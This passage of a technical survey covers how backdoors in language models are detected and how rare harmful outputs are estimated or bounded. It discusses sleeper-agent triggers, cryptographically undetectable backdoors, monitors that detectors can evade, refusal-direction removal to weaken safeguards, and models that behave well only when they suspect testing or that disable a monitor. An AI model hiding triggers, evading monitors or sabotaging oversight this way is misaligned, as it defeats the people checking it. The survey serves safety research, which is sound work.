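
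An auditor who also has the original model can compare the two directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this with backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, using methods that compare output probabilities, internal activations or weights. Each method returns a ranked list of tokens meant to describe the change. Comparing output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors, but it failed when the backdoored model closely matched the original on ordinary prompts. A TV near 0 on those prompts implies this failure, because the outputs then contain almost no evidence of the backdoor.

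The weights can still reveal the backdoor. In 11 of 12 settings, the best weight-based method of Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked a token naming the backdoor's behavior among its top ten. But the weight comparison failed against other disguises, and no single method worked against both kinds of evasion. The test also involved checking for a target word that a real auditor wouldn't know.

A suspicious word can also be harmless. A variant that searches the weights for the trigger ranked the trigger just as high in a control model that was trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The control model had learned to detect the trigger without learning to misbehave. Only running the model on the suspected trigger shows whether it changes behavior.

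*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses a model's weights to rank tokens as possible triggers, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. In the eight models trained to resist the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one part of the weights.

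Other searches find only phrases that resemble the trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), applied to a reconstruction of the "DEPLOYMENT" sleeper agent in Llama-2-7B, ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator could work from such a hint, but an automatic test that ran only these phrases would have passed the model.

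Larger benchmarks now test such methods under common conditions. *ToxScreen* (2026) contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and scores methods on whether they recover the trigger. It assumes the defender knows what kind of misbehavior the attacker wants. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but that none reliably finds the backdoor. Searches for the trigger tend to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training without a planted trigger. If a trusted P is available, one can run the same prompt on it. A jailbreak that works equally well on P isn't evidence that Q differs from P.

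### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these detectors look for traces that an attacker might learn to hide. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors leave no trace that any efficient test could find. Their results are about classifiers, which assign a label to each input. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company can later tell a customer how to change an application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

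Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Much of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored version, and no efficient tester can tell its classifiers from honest ones by querying them. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor activates only on inputs that carry a valid signature.

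A classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, as a language model does under greedy decoding, so the TV between the original and backdoored classifiers is 1 at the worst input, where their answers differ. The TV is negligible on average, and nobody without the key can efficiently find an input where it is 1, even with access to the weights. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, so an examiner with the weights might notice it without being able to activate it.

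Their second theorem shows that the mechanism can be hidden too, but only in a much narrower class of models. In random Fourier features, an older machine learning method, the first layer has random weights and training adjusts only the last layer. If certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard in the worst case, an attacker who controls only the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient examiner can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. A similar result for networks with one hidden layer assumes that sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard.

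| Models | Assumption | Examiner who can only query | Examiner with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Cannot detect the backdoor | Cannot find an input that activates it, but may see the mechanism |
| Random Fourier features | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Cannot detect the backdoor | Cannot detect the backdoor |
| Networks with one hidden ReLU layer | Sparse PCA is hard | Cannot detect the backdoor | Cannot detect the backdoor |

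These cryptographic assumptions imply that randomly generated instances of a problem are hard, so an attacker can produce a hard instance whenever needed. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee this, because a problem can be NP-hard even if most of its instances are easy.

Under the assumptions in the last two rows, any efficient test of the weights that accepts honestly trained models must accept backdoored ones almost as often. A certificate for such models needs information beyond the weights and the training data. For example, a trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure, but it would also have to prove that it drew the random numbers honestly.

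Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every network has an equivalent, similarly sized version that gradient descent leaves unchanged. The sleeper agents had no such protection, and their triggers still worked after safety training.

Neither of the two theorems that allow full access to the weights covers transformers. But Kaneko cites work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights, creating a backdoor that even an examiner with the weights cannot activate.

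### Recognizing the trigger when it arrives

A defender may only need to recognize a suspicious input when someone submits it, rather than find the trigger in advance. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender, for functions with yes-or-no outputs.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
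2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer than f at the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger must be random. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that has an exception at some input and remove the exception, and the defender couldn't tell which version was the original.

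With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and not otherwise. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of answers. To win, the defender learns a new function from about 1/(5ε) sampled inputs, labeled by the function under suspicion. The sample has at least an 80% chance of missing every input where f and f* differ, so the new function usually predicts what f would have answered. The defender repeats this with many samples, takes a vote, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's answer at the submitted input.

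For example, if ε = 10^-9 and d = 10^6, each sample has 2 × 10^8 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. A rarer trigger makes this defense easier, although it is harder to find by random sampling. If f* must agree with f almost everywhere, its answer at the trigger has to be an exception, and a function relearned from other inputs won't reproduce it.

A network with 10^11 parameters probably has a VC dimension at least that large, so this requirement would mean an ε far below 10^-11. The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can learn any function in it from examples. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a much faster defense runs the tree once on the submitted input and flags the input if the path to the answer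 is unusually long.

No efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. An attacker could use it to hide the trigger.

Practical monitors have worked well against known kinds of backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores for recognizing triggered inputs, including in a model designed to evade detectors that examine internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers on a model's activations that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability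 that a classifier rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one.

A monitor with a high score can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one prompt in a million is triggered, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt it catches. These false alarms may not be a problem if the system sends flagged prompts to a trusted P instead of blocking them. P then handles only about 1% of the traffic, and the average TV on triggered prompts falls from 1 to 0.01. But this requires the monitor to catch 99% of prompts with the attacker's trigger, and its score on known triggers doesn't guarantee that.

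### Whether ordinary training would hide a trigger this well

The strongest impossibility results require an attacker who uses cryptography, which nobody would expect ordinary training to do by accident. Christiano and colleagues, who study backdoors as an analogy for models that behave well only when they appear to be in training, also think their obfuscated construction is unlikely to arise this way. They find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in an informal sense, because nobody understands its weights. Developers also have the training data and records, which may make a trigger easier to find.

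The same analogy weakens the positive results. The game requires that the trigger be drawn at random, which doesn't happen if training itself produces the bad behavior. A defense that relearns the function might also reproduce the behavior, because a similar learning process created it.

Kaneko gives a more precise reason to doubt that training on examples can produce a cryptographic trigger. The argument assumes an attacker who can influence training only by labeling examples as triggered or not. If the resulting model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule that defines the triggers. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Training of this kind therefore can't give the model a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

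An experiment on lists of numbers is consistent with this. Kaneko tested one rule that depends on a single secret position and a second, believed to be hard to learn, that mixes all positions with secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, models learned the first rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the second rule, both models and defenders performed at chance. Llama-3-8B gave the bad reply to 30% of triggered lists and 30% of the others, so a tester would have seen the bad reply almost immediately.

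The theorem doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide these. The sleeper agents' triggers involved no cryptography. One was a date, and a tester in 2023 who didn't change the year would have missed it.

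## Estimating the probability of one rare harmful output

A company may only need to know how often its model Q does one particular thing on one prompt, such as disabling the monitor when a user asks it to free some disk space. Plain sampling would need about 3 billion trajectories to show that this happens less than once in 10^9 tasks. Several methods from 2026 need far fewer, because the company can name the behavior in advance and search for it.

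### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws trajectories from a second model that misbehaves more often than Q, then corrects for the difference. Call this second model the proposal, U. Each failure counts as Q(y)/U(y) instead of 1, so a failure that U produces 1,000 times as often as Q counts as 1/1,000. The average over all draws is Q's probability of the event A:

$$Q(A) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim U}\left[\mathbf{1}_A(y)\,\frac{Q(y)}{U(y)}\right]$$

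Here 1_A(y) is 1 if y belongs to A and 0 otherwise. The formula requires that U can produce every failure that Q can. It also requires the probability of each trajectory under both models, as does the TV estimator in the engine comparison.

Suppose only two trajectories disable the monitor. In one, the agent kills the monitor's process, and in the other, it edits the monitor's configuration file.

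| Failure | Q | U | Weight Q/U | U × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the process | 10^-6 | 0.1 | 10^-5 | 10^-6 |
| Edits the file | 9 × 10^-6 | 0.3 | 3 × 10^-5 | 9 × 10^-6 |

The last column adds up to 10^-5, Q's true failure rate. A sample of 1,000 trajectories from U contains about 100 kills and 300 edits. Their weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives 10^-5, with a typical error of 4%. Plain sampling would need about 56 million trajectories to be this accurate.

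A good proposal has to fail often, and in the same ways as Q. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the squared relative error of an estimate from N trajectories as

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

where r is U's failure rate and χ² measures how far U's mix of failures differs from Q's. In the example r is 0.4 and the bracket is 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. For plain sampling, it would be about 100,000. The χ² term is zero if U makes every failure more likely by the same factor.

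### A proposal that misses a failure

A different proposal might kill the process in 40% of trajectories but edit the file only once in 100,000. In 1,000 trajectories it kills the process about 400 times, with a weight of 2.5 × 10^-6 each, so the estimate is 10^-6, a tenth of the true rate.

There is a 99% chance that the sample contains no edits. All the observed failures then have the same weight, and the apparent error is 3.9%, slightly lower than with the good proposal. In the other 1% of cases, an edit appears with a weight of 0.9, and the estimate is about 90 times the true rate. The estimator is still correct on average, but nearly every run underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, with no sign of this in the sample.

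Yang and colleagues encountered this problem with the token "TheNitrome", which had a probability of about 10^-10. Their repeated estimates varied widely and tended to be too low. This token nevertheless showed the largest improvement over plain sampling in mean squared error, because that measure penalizes an estimate of zero by at most 1 but can penalize an overestimate by thousands. Yang and colleagues therefore score each estimate by how many factors of ten it is off. They also warn that one can't use the observed weights to verify that a proposal covers failures nobody has observed.

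### Unsafe versions of the target

For real harms, the proposal can be a version of Q with weakened safeguards. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make one by partly removing a "refusal direction" from the model's internal activations as it runs, so that it refuses less often. They find this direction by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

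Two adjustments keep U close to Q. One mixes some of Q's next-token distribution into U's at every step, so that U can produce anything Q can. The other uses the unsafe model only for the first few tokens and then switches to Q. After the switch, U and Q have the same next-token probabilities, so the rest of the reply doesn't increase the spread of the weights.

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and found that random sampling can produce harmful answers that greedy decoding misses. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Importance sampling matched the rates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near 10^-4 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up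 facts, and saved the most samples where the behavior was rarest.

The evidence that the estimates are accurate extends only down to probabilities of around 10^-4, because the reference rates came from 10,000 plain samples per request. A harmful answer with probability 10^-4 appears once on average in 10,000 samples, and 37% of the time it doesn't appear at all. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a reference rate of zero from the comparison, which removed many of the rarest cases.

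They also used the method to study how much the wording of a request matters. xAI's Grok-3 rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them adversarial. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the worst rewrite raised Phi-4's estimated rate from 5.0 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3 and Qwen2.5-7B's from zero to 14%. The rate at one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate at a close paraphrase. Plain sampling could easily confirm the 14%, but a rate of 5.0 × 10^-12 is too small to check that way.

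Given many prompts from a known distribution, one can forecast the highest failure rate among new prompts from it. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure rate above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their rewrites, and the forecast was close to the highest rates in the other 70%. Both sets came from the same process, so the test doesn't show how well the forecast would work for a trigger that none of the rewrites contained.

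### Extrapolating from an unsafe model

A related method interpolates between the unsafe model and Q. At each token, it takes a weighted average of the two models' logits, which are their scores for each possible token before conversion to probabilities. A weight of 0 on Q gives the unsafe model, and a weight of 1 gives Q. The method measures the failure rate at weights where failures are common, fits a line to the logarithm of that rate against the weight, and extends the line to a weight of 1 to estimate Q's failure rate.

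A straight line is plausible because averaging logits averages log-probabilities. For a single token,

$$\log M_\alpha(x) = \alpha \log Q(x) + (1-\alpha)\log U(x) - \log Z(\alpha)$$

where M_α is the model with weight α on Q, and Z(α) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first two terms are linear in α, but the last is not, and a harmful reply has many tokens and many possible wordings. That the line stays straight for whole replies is an empirical assumption. It held roughly for Qwen 3 4B where the failure rate was below 50%.

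The method was tested on harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to identify those the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer trajectories, and better than importance sampling. But this test measures how well the method ranks prompts, and a method could rank them perfectly even if every rate it estimated were ten times too low.

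It can also miss a failure the same way importance sampling can. If the unsafe model always kills the monitor's process and never edits the file, the line follows the rate of kills down to about 10^-6 and leaves out the edits, which are more common.

### Training a proposal for much rarer events

Yang and colleagues go further and train the proposal's parameters. Their training objective rewards a signal that should make the event more likely, and penalizes KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is meant to stop the proposal from concentrating on a few easy ways to fail, and it gets stronger when the importance weights in the latest batch become too uneven.

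They tested the method on events whose probabilities they could determine independently, mostly the appearance of a particular token. For each ordinary text, they added up the probabilities that the token comes next at each position, stopping once it appeared. On average, this sum exactly equals the probability that the token appears at all. Even texts without the token contribute to the average, so they could get accurate reference values down to 10^-9.

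In 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 trajectories to estimate token probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs. Plain sampling needed 92 million. Training each proposal took another 38,400 trajectories, but the method still used about 950 times less compute in total. Savings were smaller for events that required three tokens. For the rarest such event in which the order didn't matter, with a probability of 3.7 × 10^-6, the method used 11 times less compute. For the more common ones, training used more compute than it saved.

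This is good evidence that sampling can estimate probabilities of 10^-9 in language models. But a token is unusually easy to look for, because the model outputs its probability at every step. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding delete commands, which are a necessary step. Some rewarded trajectories can be harmless, because a separate check discards them, but their formula requires the reward to cover all the important ways to fail. If the agent sometimes destroys data by overwriting it, a proposal trained to produce delete commands may never produce those failures.

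### Reaching a rare event in steps

Other methods estimate the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which scores each sample by how close it is to the event. It keeps the highest-scoring samples, copies them, varies the copies, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the samples pass each threshold, six thresholds are enough to reach an event with probability 10^-6. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't need the target model's weights.

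In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use methods from statistical physics. They divide the work into defining the event, estimating its probability and studying examples of it. To generate examples, they cut an existing text at some point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favors extreme scores. They repeat this with stronger and weaker preferences for extreme scores, then combine the biased samples into one estimate for the original model. They demonstrated the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, by estimating how often it writes text that is very hard to read.

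Yang and colleagues tested this sampler on their token events, using 1.38 times the computation of their own method. The sampler was accurate for moderately rare tokens but never produced one with a probability below about 10^-5. An ending without the token gives little indication of which changes would bring it closer to containing the token.

The choice of score can matter a lot even for less rare events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) measures progress with the model's internal activations. For an event with a reference probability of 9.06 × 10^-5, its estimates ranged from 5.0 × 10^-5 to 1.24 × 10^-4, partly depending on which layer the activations came from. On the same event, twisted sequential Monte Carlo was off by 70%, and 7.5% of its runs returned zero. That method, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential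 Monte Carlo* (2024), learns to predict which unfinished texts are likely to end in the event and copies them.

All these methods need some sign of progress toward the event before it happens. A model that behaves normally until a particular date appears in its prompt may show no such sign.

### Estimating a risk without seeing it

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from 2024, argues for estimating the probability of a rare harmful output from a model's internal structure, without finding an input that triggers it. It focuses on a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave, perhaps too rarely to show up in testing. An honest model would almost never take a complex catastrophic action by accident, so even a rough estimate could distinguish the two.

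For example, suppose a detector calls an action catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01^20 = 10^-40, which is too small to confirm by sampling. But if a single plan activates all 20 together, the probability is 1%. An accurate estimate therefore requires knowing how the features depend on each other.

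One of the center's methods approximates the activations at each layer by a bell-shaped distribution and tracks how that distribution changes from layer to layer. The center reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. In related experiments from 2024, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. Yang and colleagues explain that the importance sampling in those experiments changed the distribution of inputs, while the newer methods mostly keep the prompt fixed and change the distribution of outputs.

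The approach would still have an advantage for some backdoors. If a signature check is visible in a model's weights, an examiner can calculate that a random input almost never passes it.

### Bounds instead of estimates

An estimate can be badly wrong if the sample misses a rare output. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds that are certain to contain the true probability that a reply to one prompt satisfies one property. A program must be able to check the property on unfinished text, and once a prefix violates it, every continuation must violate it too. One example is "the reply does not contain this email address".

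BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies. At each step it takes the most likely unfinished prefix, runs the model once to get all the next-token probabilities, and discards the continuations that violate the property. Suppose at some point finished safe replies have a total probability of 60%, prefixes that already violate the property have 15%, and unfinished prefixes have the remaining 25%. The probability of a violation is then between 15% and 40%. More steps can only narrow this range.

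Suresh and colleagues tested 12 open models on leaked email addresses, insecure code, stereotypes and toxic text, with 100 runs of the model per prompt and replies of 16 to 48 tokens. They called a prompt risky if the lower bound on the probability of a violation was at least 10%. For Qwen3-4B, 63% of the email prompts and none of the toxicity prompts were risky. On insecure code, BEAVER identified an average of 25% of prompts as risky across six models. A method that added up the probabilities of randomly sampled replies identified only 8.8%, with ten times the budget.

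These results prove that certain harms are common, but not that any harm is rare, which would take a small upper bound. BEAVER sets aside unlikely continuations to save memory, and their total probability averaged 2% to 8%. Any of them might violate the property, so the upper bound usually can't fall below a few percent. None of the toxicity prompts were risky for Phi-4, but the search used nearly its whole budget on them without reaching a conclusive answer.

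Longer replies are much harder to check exhaustively. If each token carries one bit of surprise on average, a typical 500-token reply has a probability of about 2^-500, and there are roughly 10^150 such replies. No search can list enough of them to leave only 10^-9 of the total probability unchecked. A proof about the model's structure would have to rule out whole groups of replies at once.

Suresh and colleagues drew 50 jailbreak prefixes from a specified distribution and ran BEAVER with each, so that their results would cover more than one prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B, 29 of the prefixes were risky, so with 95% confidence, between 43% and 72% of prefixes in the distribution are risky. The bound for each prompt is certain, but the estimate for the whole distribution is statistical. Suresh and colleagues cite similar sampling-based certificates for multi-turn conversations, which also hold only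 for a specified distribution.

### Why naming the behavior helps

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of one rare event, but sampling from a single distribution U can't do this for every event at once. Suppose we divide Q's possible outputs into a billion groups, each with a probability of about 10^-9 under Q. The groups' probabilities under U add up to at most 1, so at least one group has a probability of no more than 10^-9 under U. If the harmful outputs are exactly that group, sampling from U produces them no faster than sampling from Q.

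A proposal distribution can only make some outputs more likely by making others less likely. Using one to reduce the number of samples needed depends on knowing roughly where the failures are, and we don't know that for a behavior nobody has named.

For a specified behavior, a direct estimate of Q's own rate can be much more useful than a TV bound, because the estimate isn't affected by harmless differences in wording.

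Estimating the rate also requires a judge that can recognize the harmful behavior. If the judge randomly misses a fifth of the harmful replies, the error is small, since the true rate is 1.25 times the measured one. False alarms matter more, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 produces a measured rate that can't fall much below 10^-4, however safe the model is. If the judge consistently misses one kind of harm, no number of samples will reveal it. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that evade detection.

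### Many named behaviors

A developer could list many harmful behaviors and estimate the rate of each, and a long list adds little statistical difficulty. With plain sampling, the same N trajectories can be used for every behavior. If no failures are observed, the 95% confidence bound on each behavior's rate rises only from 3/N to about 10/N when the bounds on 1,000 behaviors must all hold at once.

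Importance sampling loses this advantage because a proposal that suits one behavior may be useless for another. *SCARCE* (2026) makes this criticism of Wu and Hilton's method, which needs a newly tuned proposal for each behavior. Training 1,000 proposals as Yang and colleagues do, with 38,400 trajectories each, would take about 38 million trajectories for a single prompt. That is still far below the billions that plain sampling needs at a probability of 10^-9, but the total is multiplied by the number of prompts on the list.

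The probability that at least one listed behavior occurs is at most the sum of the behaviors' rates. For a thousand behaviors at 10^-9 each, the bound is 10^-6. The bound doesn't cover behaviors that aren't on the list. One could add a catch-all, such as "anything a careful reviewer would object to", but then a single proposal distribution would have to cover every kind of objectionable output, and the reviewer would have to recognize them all.

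How much an incomplete list of harmful behaviors matters depends on why the model fails. If failures are accidents, such as an occasional insult or a careless delete command, developers can draw most of the list from experience with earlier models. A model that deliberately sabotages its work might do so in a way its developers are unlikely to have thought of. A TV bound would still limit that unlisted sabotage, and a developer who had one could use the estimates to tighten it for the listed behaviors.

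## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Developers use reinforcement learning to change how a model behaves, so they can't require the trained model Q to stay at a TV near zero from the reference model P. Instead, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence of Q from P:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If Q makes each of its outputs 22,000 times as likely as P does, the divergence is 10 nats, because e^10 is about 22,000. Training then tries to maximize

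$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible Q has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives for β = 1. It multiplies P(y) by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this ideal Q makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as P does. Real training only approximates the ideal, so this limit may not hold for the model that comes out.

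### Why developers penalize KL

KL divergence adds up exactly over tokens, as it did over the coin flips:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A trainer can use the two models' next-token probabilities on text that Q has just written to compute each token's term in the KL divergence, and then adjust Q's weights to reduce it. Total variation does not split into a sum of per-token terms in this way.

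KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose P never deletes a user's files and Q does so once in 1,000 tasks but otherwise behaves like P. Then KL(Q‖P) is infinite, while KL(P‖Q) is only 0.001. Reinforcement learning normally uses KL(Q‖P), so if the divergence is finite, Q can't do anything that is impossible under P.

But KL is harder to certify from samples than TV is. The TV estimator in the engine comparison averages scores between 0 and 1, which limits how much an unseen trajectory can matter. KL averages log ratios, which have no upper limit. Suppose P deletes files once in 10^9 tasks and Q does so once in 1,000. Each deletion in a sample from Q adds 13.8 nats to the sum of log ratios, but 100 trajectories have a 90% chance of containing no deletions, in which case the measured divergence is almost zero.

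### From KL to total variation

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a bound on TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

Pinsker's inequality also holds for KL(P‖Q), since TV is the same in both directions. When ten flips of the fair coin are compared with ten flips of the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, each flip adds about 0.02 nats of KL. The total is 0.2 nats, so the TV is at most 0.32. The true TV is 0.26, while the single-flip distances add up to 1. If every token adds the same amount of KL, Pinsker's bound grows with the square root of the length.

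At a KL of 2 nats, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible TV, so it is uninformative. Because the bound scales with the square root of the KL, guaranteeing a small TV requires a much smaller KL. For a TV of at most 10^-6, the KL must be at most 2 × 10^-12. Spread over 10,000 tokens, that is 2 × 10^-16 nats per token, so the two models' next-token probabilities could typically differ by only about two parts in 100 million, which can be less than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

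The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality covers larger divergences. *On $f$-Divergences* (2018) gives it in a form equivalent to

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}}$$

This bound is below 1 for every finite KL. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026) uses the smaller of Pinsker's bound and a slightly looser version of this one, 1 − ½e^(−KL). Pinsker's is smaller when the KL is below about 1.63 nats.

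| KL in nats | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^-12 | 10^-6 | 1.4 × 10^-6 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | No information | 0.99998 |

A TV bound of 0.99998 allows the probability of a behavior to change by almost any amount, and Q can nearly reach that bound. If a set of outputs has probability e^-10 under P, and Q writes only those outputs, in the same proportions as P, the KL is exactly 10 nats and the TV is 0.99995.

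### What 10 nats allow for a rare event

We can get a better bound for one rare event by skipping TV. Sort the outputs into those in the event A and those outside it. This is a form of processing, which can't increase KL, so the divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions is at most KL(Q‖P). *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses such reductions to derive bounds for arbitrary distributions. With p = P(A) and q = Q(A), we have

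$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

No formula solves this exactly for q, but as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes, a computer can do it numerically, and the result is never worse than Pinsker's. A simpler bound, which is close to exact at around 10 nats but far too loose when the KL is small, is

$$Q(A) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log 2}{\log(1/P(A))}$$

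For an event with probability 10^-9 under P, log(1/P(A)) is 20.7. With a KL of 10 nats, the bound is 10.7/20.7, or about 0.52. So a catastrophe that P causes once in a billion tasks could happen in half of Q's tasks. No argument from KL alone can improve on this, because some Q reaches the limit. It produces the catastrophe 52% of the time and otherwise writes P's ordinary outputs. Solving the first inequality numerically gives the exact limit for each KL:

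| KL in nats | Highest possible Q(A) if P(A) = 10^-9 |
|---|---|
| 4 × 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

Keeping the catastrophe to at most double its original rate requires a KL of about 4 × 10^-10. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained agents with far larger KL budgets of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

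These figures are for a single prompt. Training normally penalizes the average KL over prompts, which a rare trigger barely changes. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the KL on that prompt is 100 nats, the average rises by only 0.0001 nats.

### KL bounds in safety methods

Three methods from 2026 use these or closely related inequalities to make more limited claims about safety. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) fine-tune reasoning models that answer harmful requests too readily. A frozen copy of the model writes the training data, with an added instruction to refuse when the prompt is harmful. A guard model then discards replies it classifies as unsafe, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the rest.

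Their first bound applies to benign prompts. Let P be the frozen copy, Q the fine-tuned model, and α the probability that the guard accepts P's reply. P⁺ is the distribution of P's accepted replies, and δ is KL(P⁺‖Q). Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\delta/2} + 1 - \alpha$$

The first term comes from Pinsker's inequality, and the second is the exact change from discarding replies. If δ is 0.02 and the guard accepts 99% of replies, the probability of any event at that prompt, such as a correct answer, changes by at most 0.11.

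The second bound also applies to harmful prompts, with P⁺ replaced by the distribution of accepted replies written under the instruction to refuse. The guard rejects Q's reply with probability at most 1 − e^(−δ). This bound has no square root, so when δ is 10^-6 it is about 10^-6, while Pinsker's inequality would give 7 × 10^-4. It is much tighter because the training distribution contains no rejected replies, so any probability Q assigns to them must come from the accepted ones, which raises δ.

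Both bounds use the true divergence at each prompt, which can be larger than the training loss suggests, and "safe" means only that the guard accepts the reply. Lee and colleagues report that harmful replies from Qwen3-4B on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 38.2% to 9.6%. If the guard that scored this test was the same one that filtered the data, the second bound implies that the average δ on those prompts was at least 0.10 nats.

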